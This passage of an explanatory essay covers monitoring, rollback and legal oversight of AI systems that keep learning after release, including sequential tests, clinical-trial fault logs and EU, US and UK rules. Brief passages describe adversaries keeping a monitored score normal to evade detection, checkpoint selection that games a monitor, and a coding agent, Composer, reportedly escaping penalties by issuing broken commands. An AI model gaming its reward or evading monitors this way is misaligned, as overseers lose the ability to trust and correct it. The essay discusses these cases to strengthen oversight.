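Infrastructure, security and legal compliance also need monitoring. They are three of the six kinds of monitoring that Rao, Keller and colleagues describe in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), which draws on US government workshops with about 200 outside experts. The experts complained that they had no trusted standards to monitor against and that it was unclear what to do after finding an anomaly. How people interact with AI systems made up a larger share of their comments than of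 the published research, which suggests that researchers have neglected the subject.

### Change in the system and change in the world

Suppose reported regret rises from 1.0% to 1.6% in the month after an update. It is also the month of school exams, when many people regret any time they spend on videos. In the holdout group, which still has the old version, regret rises from 1.0% to 1.4%. Exams affect both groups, so the update accounts for what is left:

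$$(1.6 - 1.0) - (1.4 - 1.0) = 0.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

Without the holdout group, the team would blame the update for three times as much regret as it caused.

The comparison can also reveal harm that does not show up in overall regret. If regret stays at 1.0% with the new version over the summer but falls to 0.8% in the holdout group, the update has kept its users from getting the same improvement. The method works only if users were assigned to the groups at random, and it still misses any harm that affects both groups.

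### Why a threshold needs statistics

The app's Reward Report calls for a review when regret reaches 1.1%, up from 1.0% at release. A rule of thumb gives the number of survey answers that each group must supply to detect such a rise:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

In this formula, p is the average of the two rates and δ is the difference between them. The factor of 16 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (its significance level). With p at 0.0105 and δ at 0.001, each group needs about 166,000 answers. Even if the main group is far larger, the holdout group needs about 83,000. If 1,000 of its members answer each week, collecting them takes more than a year and a half.

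Detecting larger effects takes far fewer answers. In the app's August review, regret among people who watched past midnight had risen from 1.9% to 2.9%, and detecting that rise takes about 3,700 answers per group. But the team has to pick the group in advance, because if it searches through 100 groups at the 5% level, it will find about five apparent effects even when nothing has changed.

Frequent checks can produce too many false alarms. A company that tests a new checkpoint every five hours makes 1,752 checks a year. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the company should expect about 18, or one every three weeks. Engineers who have investigated a dozen of them may well ignore the next alarm, even if it is real. The company could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, so that the chance of any false alarm in the year is only 1%. But each check would then need a false-alarm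 rate of about 1 in 175,000, and would miss much of the real harm.

### Tests that allow constant checking

A *sequential test* lets the team look at the results after every answer without raising the risk of a false alarm. One version works like a series of bets. Suppose equal numbers of people answer the survey in the updated group and the holdout group. If the update has no effect on regret, the next regretful answer is equally likely to come from either group, whatever the season. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each regretful answer, bets a third of its balance that the answer will come from the updated group. A correct bet multiplies the balance by 4/3 and a wrong one by 2/3, so on average the monitor gains nothing if the update is harmless.

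In a fair game, a player has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever multiplying their money by 100, however long they play. If the team raises the alarm when the monitor's money reaches 100 times its starting amount, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, no matter how often the team checks. If the update has doubled regret from 1% to 2%, two-thirds of regretful answers come from the updated group. The alarm then comes after about 80 regretful answers, or 5,400 answers in all.

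The same stake fails when the harm is smaller. If regret is 1.1% in one group and 1.0% in the other, the monitor wins only 52% of its bets and gradually loses its money. A stake of about 5% would detect the harm, but only after roughly 390,000 answers. Since nobody knows how large the harm will be, practical methods spread the money over several stakes or adjust the stake as they go.

### Comparing new data with old

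*Conformal test martingales* apply the betting idea where there is no holdout group. (A martingale is the mathematical term for a player's money in a fair game.) Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, explain how they work. The monitor gives each new case a score for strangeness, such as the error in the app's prediction of watch-time. It then calculates p, the share of all scores, old and new, that are at least as high. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The monitor multiplies its money by

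$$1 + b(p - 0.5)$$

where b is −1, 0 or 1, and the monitor chooses it before seeing p. Strange cases have a low p, so a run of them rewards a bet of −1. If every p were 0.2, the money would grow by 30% each time and pass 100 at the 18th case.

"Nothing has changed" is a demanding condition, because the order of the cases must carry no information. People watch more on Saturdays than on Tuesdays, so a naive monitor could raise an alarm over an ordinary weekend. A recommender that learns is also supposed to change what people watch. The method is much better suited to quantities that should stay the same, such as prediction errors adjusted for the day of the week.

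A change in the data isn't always harmful. Prinster and colleagues use the example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, the software's inputs change but its predictions remain good. If a new microbe makes children severely ill, the patients' ages look normal but the predictions are wrong. Their method, WATCH, runs one monitor on the inputs alone and another on the prediction errors, with an adjustment for mild changes in the inputs. If only the input monitor raises an alarm, the change is probably harmless. If both do, the inputs have changed too much for the adjustment to correct. If only the error monitor does, similar patients now have different outcomes than before.

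In tests on three datasets, WATCH took between 116 and 190 cases on average to detect a harmful change, less than a third as many as a comparable method needed when it tracked errors directly. Replacing WATCH's strict limit on false alarms with a looser one, which allowed about one every 20,000 cases, shortened the delay by only 12–18%. But the error monitor needs data on who actually developed sepsis, and in many applications such outcomes become known late or never.

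The choice of comparison data also matters. If the monitor adds each new case to its comparison set, strange cases become part of the standard and later ones stop looking strange. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) recommends a fixed set to reduce this contamination. But a fixed set is only a sample, and its chance features can look like a change. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) corrects for this by applying a penalty to every bet the monitor makes. In its simplest form, at 95% confidence, the penalty prevents a monitor with 1,000 reference cases from detecting any change that moves the average p by less than about 0.04. With 100,000 reference cases, the limit falls to about 0.004.

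During long quiet periods, the monitor also loses money on small bets for months, so it has little left when a change comes. Liu and colleagues' method reserves some money for a fresh start at every step. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases, it detected changes two to five times faster than earlier methods. Liu and colleagues also prove that some extra delay is unavoidable, because the evidence a monitor needs grows with the logarithm of the quiet period's length. With an alarm threshold of 100, a monitor needs roughly four times as much evidence after a million normal cases as it does at the start.

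### When someone adapts to the monitor

The limit on false alarms holds even when someone is trying to evade the monitor, but quick detection is no longer guaranteed, because it depends on changes showing up in the scores. Spammers who learn which score the app monitors can keep that score normal while changing something else. Choosing checkpoints by whether they pass the monitor can unintentionally have the same effect.

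*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that passing a test cannot limit what an adversary does afterwards. Singh also shows that continued monitoring can do so if it comes with the power to revoke the system's permission to act, though the system then completes fewer tasks.

### What went wrong in the Oralytics trial

Oralytics was a clinical trial of an app that learned during use when to encourage people to brush their teeth. It ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*). Each patient had a toothbrush with sensors and took part for 70 days. Twice a day, the algorithm decided whether to send a prompt to the patient's phone. It updated its policy every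 Sunday using data from all patients. Its reward was brushing quality, minus a penalty for prompts likely to make later ones less effective.

In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) sorted possible faults into three levels of severity. Red faults, such as sending far too many prompts, harm participants or ruin the data, and need immediate repair. Yellow faults, such as missing sensor data, stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly. Green faults only need to be recorded so that analysts can allow for them later. Software emailed the engineers about most faults, and staff checked a dashboard every day to see how many prompts each person was due to get.

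| What failed | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's server went down twice, over two days each time | 23, then 24 | Each phone followed the last schedule it had saved |
| The algorithm could not read its own database, on three days | 1, 1 and 5 | A coin toss decided each prompt |
| Data on app use did not arrive, on eight days | 1 each day | The system stored the faulty data but did not learn from it |

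The saved schedules helped the most people. Every morning the algorithm planned well beyond that day, so a phone that lost contact still had a schedule to follow. The coin toss is acceptable because an unnecessary prompt about brushing does little harm. A coin toss would be dangerous for an insulin pump, which would need a fixed rule approved by a doctor as its fallback.

Some faults got past the fallbacks. Early in the trial, staff noticed on the dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the software that passed on its decisions had not waited long enough for them and had sent out blank schedules. Engineers fixed this the next business day. Another fault saved seven participants' data incorrectly, so the researchers had to leave those people out of their analysis.

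A second trial, MiWaves, used a similar algorithm to help 122 young adults cut down on cannabis. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes an error on the trial's first day. Staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the algorithm did not receive this information and gave one participant the decision meant for another. Later, the computer ran out of memory twice and parts of the system crashed. The team added a low-memory warning, which later went off once and prompted the engineers to add memory. MiWaves had more detailed checks than Oralytics. These checks took longer to build but made faults quicker to trace.

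Neither trial detected an unreasonable number of prompts or a probability outside its set limits. The faults that occurred were mostly ordinary software failures, which is a good reason to monitor infrastructure. But Trella and colleagues define a failure of learning as a technical one, such as malformed data, and exclude changes in the population. Most of their alarms would not have gone off if the algorithm had processed its data correctly but drawn the wrong conclusions from it.

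After the trial, the researchers checked whether the algorithm had learned anything false. It seemed to have learned that morning prompts helped people who had been brushing badly, had received several prompts that week and had not opened the app the day before. The researchers simulated the trial 500 times, assuming that prompts had no effect on such people, and the same pattern appeared, so it was probably due to chance. In the evening, for people who had received few prompts, the real results differed clearly from the simulated ones. A similar check during use could show a team whether a policy is responding to noise before it has done so for months.

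### Limits on drift, update logs and fixed parts

A working system can still drift from the version evaluators tested. Oxford AIGI suggests limiting drift, logging what the system learns, and separating the parts that learn from the parts that stay fixed, but concedes that none of these measures is fully developed.

A drift limit triggers a new evaluation when the system has moved too far from the tested version. This distance is hard to measure well. Engineers can easily calculate how far the parameters have moved, but a small movement might remove a refusal that a large one would leave intact. Differences in behaviour are more informative, though an average can hide the ones that matter. Suppose a coding assistant answers 10,000 test requests, ten of which ask for malware. If it begins to comply with all ten, 99.9% of its answers are unchanged. The team should therefore set a separate limit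 for dangerous requests, measured from the original version to reduce bio-creep. Improvements can also cross a drift limit, so crossing it should lead to a review rather than an automatic rollback.

Drift is easier to control if the team can read what the system has learned. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that learn on the job, contrasts limited, readable updates with updates that are neither. If an agent stores its lessons as text, its developer can filter them and remove them when the agent strays too far from the tested version. This is much harder when the lessons are in the parameters. But agents can also copy text easily and pass a bad habit on to one another.

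An update log records what the system learned, when, and from which data. Oralytics stored every policy update with the data behind it, the code version and the random seeds, so that researchers could reconstruct the algorithm's decisions. Keeping all of this is manageable when the data covers 79 people's toothbrushing, but a chatbot's log would contain private conversations. The experts at the US workshops worried that monitoring itself could intrude on people's privacy. A company could permanently record which batches of data went into each version, but delete the batches after a set time.

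Nobody knows how to isolate the parameters behind a model's refusals from the parameters that learn. Fixed components outside the model are more practical. In Oralytics, a fixed rule kept the probability of sending a prompt within set limits, whatever the algorithm learned. The researchers used the rule mainly to keep their data useful, but such a rule also limits how badly a policy can behave. A coding assistant could have a frozen filter that checks each reply for malware, although the filter would gradually fall behind as the assistant became more skilful.

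Oxford AIGI also hopes that engineers will one day be able to check after every update whether the internal mechanisms behind a refusal are still there. This might give a warning before behaviour changes, but current tools for examining a model's internals are designed for models that do not change.

### Who may stop the system, and what happens next

The engineer on duty should be able to pause learning or switch to a fallback without asking anyone, because both steps are easy to reverse. Restarting should require the agreement of someone whose targets do not depend on the product's growth, since the product team will usually be impatient to resume.

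| Step | In the video app | What it does not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Pause retraining and, if the harm is serious, show a simple list of videos that staff have checked | Harm that has already happened |
| Roll back | Restore a version from before the harm began | Changes in users and creators |
| Quarantine the data | Keep reactions to the bad version out of training | Other models that have already trained on them |
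| Notify | Tell users, parents and creators what happened and when | Harm to people whom the company cannot reach |
| Repair | Reset distorted recommendations and restore videos that the app wrongly hid | Lost sleep, lost income |

Pausing retraining alone leaves the faulty version in use, so it is enough only when the fault is still small. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, which had a known good predecessor. Choosing which version to restore is harder if the harm built up slowly. A company that releases a version every five hours would have released about 200 in six weeks, and the one before the alarm could be nearly as bad as the latest. Companies therefore need to keep old versions for at least as long as their slowest measure takes to reveal a problem. If a problem takes three months to show up in measures of regret, a one-month archive may contain no version worth restoring.

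Rollback can also fail because of the data. Suppose the bad version ran for six days and the app trains on the last 30 days of viewing. A fifth of the training data then records how people reacted to the bad version, and the next retraining could bring back some of its behavior. The third Oralytics fallback is a good example to follow because it kept faulty data without learning from it. Deleting the data immediately would destroy evidence of what went wrong. If the model has already trained on the data, the team must return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain, because no one can reliably remove the effect of particular data from a model's parameters.

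A useful notice about a fault identifies the decisions people should review. A hospital needs a list of the patients the software assessed while it was faulty. Someone who asked a chatbot whether to leave their job needs to know that the version they used was too ready to agree with users. The law may also require a report to a regulator, but that does not help someone who is about to act on the chatbot's advice.

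The right repair depends on which effects remain after the fault is fixed. A customer with a false booking confirmation needs a refund or a real booking. A user whose feed was changed by a faulty update may have followed accounts whose posts will keep appearing after the update is withdrawn, as happened in the trial on X. The app could list the accounts each user followed while the update was live and offer to unfollow them.

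### Why rollback is incomplete

Suppose a viewer's taste moves towards whatever the app shows, closing 10% of the remaining gap each week. When the old version returns and shows the old mix of videos, the gap that is left after n weeks is

$$g_n = 0.9^n g_0$$

where g₀ is the gap on the day of the rollback. Half of it has gone after seven weeks, and a 90% recovery takes 22 weeks. Speed of detection matters for the same reason. A bad version that runs for one week moves the viewer's taste 10% of the way towards what it shows, and one that runs for ten weeks moves it 65% of the way.

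Recovery may take even longer than 22 weeks, because that estimate assumes the restored version shows what it used to show. A recommender responds to each viewer's recent history, which the bad version helped create. If the restored version now shows a mix halfway between the viewer's original taste and their present one, the gap between the two closes by only 5% a week, and a 90% recovery takes 45 weeks. The team can shorten this by having the restored version ignore viewing from the bad period. That also discards changes of taste unrelated to the update, so letting viewers choose whether to exclude that period would be fairer.

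Some effects of a bad version last after it is replaced, although these calculations assume that users' tastes recover. Deploying a new checkpoint will not reconcile a person with a brother they stopped speaking to on a chatbot's advice. Creators who bought equipment and hired staff to make the videos that the bad version favoured may keep making them, and the restored version will choose from what they upload. The team should keep comparing affected users with the holdout group after restoring the old version, and keep the incident open until the difference between them is gone.

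## Legal duties and outside oversight after release

A company can drop its own drift limit, or its promise to keep a holdout group, when either becomes inconvenient. Legal duties are harder to drop, but lawmakers have to tie each one to something outsiders can identify, such as a sale, a large change, a date or an injury. The sale is a sensible trigger for a toaster, but a system that retrains every few hours may change a great deal after it is sold, so newer laws use other triggers.

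| Legal design | What triggers a duty | What the operator has to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approved in advance (US medical devices) | A change outside the plan | Apply for a new authorisation | In use |
| Reassessment (EU AI Act, high-risk systems) | A new purpose, or an unplanned change that affects compliance | Repeat the original assessment | Due from December 2027 |
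| Yearly review (EU Digital Services Act) | The calendar, or a major new feature | Assess and reduce risks, and pay for an audit | In force |
| Liability (US courts) | Harm to someone who sues | Pay damages | In use |

### Changes approved in advance

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting manufacturers update medical software under rules agreed beforehand. Feng and colleagues studied the risk of bio-creep under this approach. The proposal became final guidance in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The manufacturer submits a three-part plan with its application to sell the device. For the software that advises doctors on stroke patients, the plan might include the following.

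| Part of the plan | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | Retrain on images from new scanners, for the same patients and the same purpose |
| Method for making and testing them | Test each version on 2,000 new scans. It must detect at least 87% of blocked arteries overall and 85% in patients over 75 |
| Assessment of their impact | The software may recommend more transfers of older patients, which could fill specialist wards |

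If the FDA authorises this plan, the manufacturer can retrain the software for a new scanner without applying again, but would need a new application to use it to detect brain tumours.

Few manufacturers have used the option so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted plans for 28 (16.7%) of the 168 such devices that the agency cleared or approved in 2024. Of those 28 devices, 15 were in radiology. One manufacturer used its plan to update Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. These fixed targets limit bio-creep because a series of small losses cannot take the software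 below them.

Fibresolve's manufacturer retrained a locked model, tested it and released the result. The device does not learn while doctors use it, and the whole market seems to work this way. More than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning had FDA authorisation by June 2026, and they are generally locked once on sale, according to Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*. The plans are therefore a tested way to approve batch updates, but there is little sign that anyone has used one for a device that learns continuously. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* also stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning.

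The plans need thresholds, and the FDA's non-binding guidance leaves much of the work of setting them to manufacturers. Afdideh and colleagues turn the thresholds into rules that software can apply. Their system, AEGIS, assigns each retrained model one of four decisions, from approval to rejection. It separately raises an alarm if the version already in use looks unsafe, so it can report when a hospital has a failing model and no acceptable replacement.

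AEGIS was tested on a model that predicts sepsis. The original version caught 72.3% of cases. A later version caught 70.2%, which was above the minimum, but AEGIS referred it for clinical review because it had fallen more than 1.5 percentage points below the original. The next version caught 69.7%, yet AEGIS approved it while raising an alarm about the version in use. The thresholds were illustrative, but a regulator who received such rules in advance could run them on test cases and ask the manufacturer to explain results like these.

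Adverse-event reports are a poor substitute for this kind of checking. If the stroke software's detection rate falls from 87% to 77%, it misses ten more of every hundred patients with a blocked artery, but doctors would have missed some patients anyway and no single scan reveals the decline. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 reports to the FDA about 823 AI devices, which found that the reporting system cannot record gradual drift because it does not count as an adverse event.

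China is stricter and does not allow medical devices to learn during use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A manufacturer that changes the algorithm normally has to apply again. One that only adds training data has to apply again if performance differs by a statistically significant amount from the last registered version. Whether a difference is significant depends heavily on the number of test cases. A rise in accuracy from 90% to 91% is not significant if the manufacturer tests each version on a separate set of 1,000 cases, but it is with sets of 10,000. A manufacturer could therefore avoid a new application by testing on fewer cases. A threshold for the size of the change, with a minimum number of test cases, would prevent this.

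### Learner plates for medical AI in Britain

In September 2026 an independent commission set up by Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, recommended authorising new models in stages (*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, MHRA, 2026). Hospitals would first use a model under close supervision, and it would get fuller authorisation only after performing safely with real patients. Monitoring would then continue for as long as the model was in use.

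The two recommendations depend on each other. A model that has earned full authorisation can lose an ability the next time it is retrained, whereas a human driver who passes the test is unlikely to forget how to brake. A provisional stage, like a learner driver's period on L-plates, is therefore not enough on its own, because it would only delay the single test.

The commission also wants the public to be able to look up a device's safety record, and the regulator to have stronger powers. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that these powers include fines, and that the commission wants a way to authorise planned changes in advance, because current rules make routine updates difficult. Contracts between manufacturers and hospitals would set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff do not carry all the responsibility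 after release. Such a contract could help the doctor who never heard about the stroke software's update, by specifying who had to tell her.

The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) accepted all 44 recommendations in October, though this does not make them law. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, stronger rules on monitoring devices after sale were in place by June 2026, but the provisions on change control plans were still in draft. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the MHRA has since opened applications for a third round of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out regulation on real products, and that this round will focus on safety after release.

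Monitoring may be harder for the NHS than writing the rules is for the regulator. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, a charity that supplied much of the commission's evidence, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to do it. A hospital with forty AI products would need staff who can tell whether a model is failing or the hospital's patients have changed.

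### When a change is large enough to reassess

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those that assess loan applicants or diagnose patients. Before selling one, the provider has to complete a *conformity assessment*, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The rules on later changes depend on whether a change counts as a *substantial modification*. Ferrario and Hatherley explain how these rules apply, and the stroke software can illustrate them.

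| Change to the stroke software | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The provider starts selling it to detect brain tumours | Yes, because its intended purpose has changed |
| The provider retrains it every month, within limits documented at the first assessment | No, because the change was planned |
| An unplanned update makes it much less accurate for older patients | Yes, if it affects compliance with the Act |
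| An unplanned update changes a menu colour | No |

The second row shows the EU's nearest equivalent to the American plan, and the Act expressly allows it for systems that continue to learn. But Afdideh and colleagues point out that what counts as substantial is still unclear, and that no EU instrument is a full equivalent to the FDA's procedure. EU law on medical devices, which applies alongside the AI Act, does not explicitly provide for algorithms that learn after release. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* suggests that manufacturers may respond by freezing their models. Freezing makes the devices easier to regulate, but a frozen model can become less accurate when a hospital replaces its scanners.

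Article 15 of the AI Act addresses behavioural feedback by requiring providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a bank's software mistakenly refuses most applicants from one district, the bank has no data on whether they would have repaid and so can't use its records to correct the mistake. The bank could meet the duty by approving a small random sample of the applicants the software would have refused.

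Article 15 leaves a gap for batch retraining, because a provider that retrains every three months could argue that each version is a new, finished product that does not "continue to learn". The duty also does little about exogenous feedback, such as the traffic in Los Gatos, which can build up around software that does not learn.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how high-risk systems perform throughout their lives. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for the most widespread cases or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties would help with a sudden failure. A slow decline would appear only in the monitoring data, so a provider that chose its measures badly might never notice the decline or report it.

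These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Most video feeds are not on the Act's list of high-risk systems.

Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had separate duties since August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which the Act presumes to carry systemic risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. *Position* notes that the accompanying Code of Practice also calls for monitoring after release. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict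 their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

A threshold based on training computation works poorly for a model that keeps learning after release. Suppose a provider releases a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, then uses 10²² operations a day to train it on users' conversations. The model crosses a threshold of 10²⁵ after 200 days, without a new release. It may have become dangerous long before then, or not at all. Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues more generally in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that the computation used in the original training becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do once use adds to its abilities. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful models, has the same weakness.

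### Yearly reviews of large platforms

Video feeds fall under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act, which puts special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these platforms must assess whether their design and algorithms create serious risks, including risks to users' mental health and to elections, and pay for an independent audit. They must also reduce the risks they find. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

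A platform must repeat the risk assessment before it introduces any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. This rule works well for a visible change, such as autoplay, but a recommender can learn to provoke its users without anybody introducing a feature, so the next assessment could be eleven months away. The Commission could close much of this gap by treating an oversight metric that crosses a limit as a reason for an early assessment.

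The most relevant enforcement so far concerns TikTok. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. It also criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night. TikTok can respond before a final decision, but the Commission has already treated the choice of what to monitor as part of a platform's legal duty. The team behind the hypothetical video app looked at late-night viewing only after its regret figures had risen.

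The Act also gives approved researchers a right to request data from these platforms, including non-public data. If platforms comply, this data could reveal what recommenders learn about their users, which the trials in live feeds seldom showed. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### American laws and lawsuits

American states have focused mostly on regulating products for children. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, bars platforms from giving a child a feed that uses the child's personal data to choose posts, unless a parent agrees. In September 2025, a federal appeals court refused to block most of the law. SB 976 restricts what a system observes but not its reward. It covers a recommender that has stopped learning but still uses a child's viewing history. It seems not to cover a feed that learns which videos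 keep children in general watching and shows them to everyone.

Another California law, SB 243, has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind children to take a break at least every three hours. An earlier draft also restricted giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps gamblers at slot machines, but legislators removed that part. The final law therefore regulates some of what a chatbot tells people but does not stop developers from training it to keep them talking.

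Much of the pressure comes from lawsuits. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have blamed product design instead. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's case against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, to proceed on the theory that the app was a defective product. The parties settled in January 2026. Two months later a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their apps and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she became addicted to them as a child.

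A verdict comes years after the harm, and by then the app may have had thousands of versions. The court has to establish which ones the plaintiff used and what they rewarded. This can be almost impossible if the company has deleted its old checkpoints, so courts and legislators have good reason to require companies to keep them.

### Three branches of law for three kinds of feedback

In their 2022 white paper, Gilbert and colleagues match each kind of feedback to a branch of law.

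| Feedback | Branch of law | The question for a court or agency |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Antitrust | Does the system give one company too much power over a market or public service? |
| Behavioural | Liability | Should the company have foreseen what the system learned? |
| Exogenous | Administrative law | Has a private system taken over a public authority's job? |

American courts judge many restraints on competition by a *rule of reason*, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Gilbert and colleagues want companies to record the designs they rejected as well as the one they chose. If a fleet of self-driving cars restricts its rivals' access to a junction, a court could use these records to consider whether a rejected design would have kept traffic moving without the restriction. The authorities could also treat a dominant fleet as a *common carrier*, like a railway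 that has to serve everyone on fair terms.

An antitrust case has already limited the data one pricing system may learn from. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. In the settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to train its models on landlords' private data only if the data was at least a year old, and to accept an outside monitor. Because the data limit applies to the system's inputs, nobody has to prove that the system learned to collude.

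The case for antitrust action would be stronger if chatbots learned from each customer. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects that changing AI providers would then be like dismissing an employee with months of experience in the organisation. Companies with the most users would also get the most feedback, so their models would improve fastest. Patel thinks providers might withhold their best models from businesses that keep their data out of training.

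Antitrust is a good way to deal with a company that has too much power but a poor way to fix a bad reward, because more competition would not necessarily improve the rewards that systems are trained on. Five small video apps competing for people's evenings might each try harder than one large app to keep them awake. In El and Zou's simulations, audiences rewarded some of the competing models for making things up.

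Under *strict liability*, a company pays for harm that its product causes even if it was careful. Under *negligence*, the injured person has to show that the company failed to guard against a harm it could have foreseen. Foreseeability is harder to prove for a system that learns. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a fleet of cars that learns to exploit a neighbourhood's traffic signals, at other drivers' expense. The designers may have failed to record the risk, the fleet's managers may have hidden their report, or the city may have read it and allowed the cars anyway. Successive Reward Reports would help a court determine which of these happened.

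A company that writes down a risk creates evidence that it foresaw the harm, so its lawyers may advise it to write less. Legislators could correct this by requiring the report, or courts could count its absence against the company. Public accounts of past failures also make similar failures easier to foresee. Cursor has described how Composer escaped punishment by issuing broken commands, so another developer whose agent does the same would find it harder to argue that the behavior was unforeseeable.

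Administrative law generally requires public authorities to give reasons for serious decisions. Gilbert and colleagues imagine a state using a reinforcement learning system to recommend which businesses to close in a pandemic. The officials do not understand the technical choices and the vendor does not understand public health, so nobody may be able to explain a particular closure. Gilbert and colleagues cite a proposal by the legal scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz to hold such a system to the same constitutional limits as the government. A court would ask whether the system does a job that traditionally belongs only to government, whether the state pushed the company into acting, and whether the state and the company are deeply entangled. Software that ran a city's traffic lights would have a fair chance of being held to those limits.

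These branches of law are useful, but their scope does not closely match the three kinds of feedback. Liability can apply when a frozen chatbot responds badly to what a user types, which is a case of control feedback. Administrative law does not apply to a private video app just because creators have begun making angrier videos for it, although that is a clear case of exogenous feedback.

In *Accountability infrastructure*, Lubin and Gilbert (2023) argue that content moderation suits acute harms, such as a single dangerous post, but not widespread effects on mental health or social trust. For these they propose an approach borrowed from public health, in which platforms would measure effects on the population as part of product design, and limits on optimisation would be based on the results. A regulator might, for example, require a platform to show that a change does not worsen teenagers'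 sleep before keeping it. Such a limit leaves the company to choose the reward, and it depends on long experiments with a holdout group.

### Who is responsible for what a model learns from its users

Wilf-Townsend describes a harder liability case. A developer carefully trains a model not to discriminate by race, and another company adapts it for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it for months and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but probably could not have detected or prevented it, and the developer, which understands the model best, did not cause it.

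Today the companies that build the leading models have both the expertise and most of the control, which makes them the obvious target for regulation. If models learned from each user, developers would still have the expertise but less of the control. *Position* recommends rules on how developers run their companies alongside rules on models. Learning from each user would weaken the company rules, because important changes to a model could happen after its release.

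It is probably best to divide responsibility by what each party can control. The developer could limit how far the model may learn, run automatic tests for discrimination on every customer's copy, and switch off learning in any copy that fails. The company between the developer and the insurance agent knows insurance law and could choose the tests. The agent should be liable for deliberately teaching the model to break the law and for ignoring a clear warning. Making careless users pay all the damages would achieve little, since few could spot the problem and many could not afford to pay.

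Wilf-Townsend raises a privacy concern about continuous monitoring. To find out what an assistant has learned from a doctor or a lawyer, an inspector may have to read what that person told it. Inspectors should start by running standard test questions on each copy, because this would reveal much less about its user than reading the conversations.

### Whether to fix the rules now

Patel thinks it would be a mistake to lock in safety rules now. Most proposals assume that a company trains a model, checks it and then releases it. If a model learned from millions of working sessions every day, the moment between training and release would no longer be especially important. If governments want safety evaluations anyway, he prefers monthly or quarterly inspections to a single check before release.

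His description of the problem is right, and it already applies to recommenders and to Cursor's coding model, which weakens the case for waiting. Lawmakers can regulate a feed that learns today without predicting how chatbots will learn in 2030. Some of his other predictions are also reasons to act early. If the leading companies' advantages compound and their customers become locked in, those companies will be harder to regulate in five years. He also expects companies to release their best models sooner so they can learn from more users, which is a reason to keep a check before release.

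A law that fixes a method by naming a particular benchmark or amount of computation could be obsolete within a year. A duty to retest after significant changes, keep old versions and report serious harm would still apply after most changes in technology. Legislators can leave the tests and thresholds to a regulator and require it to revise them every year.

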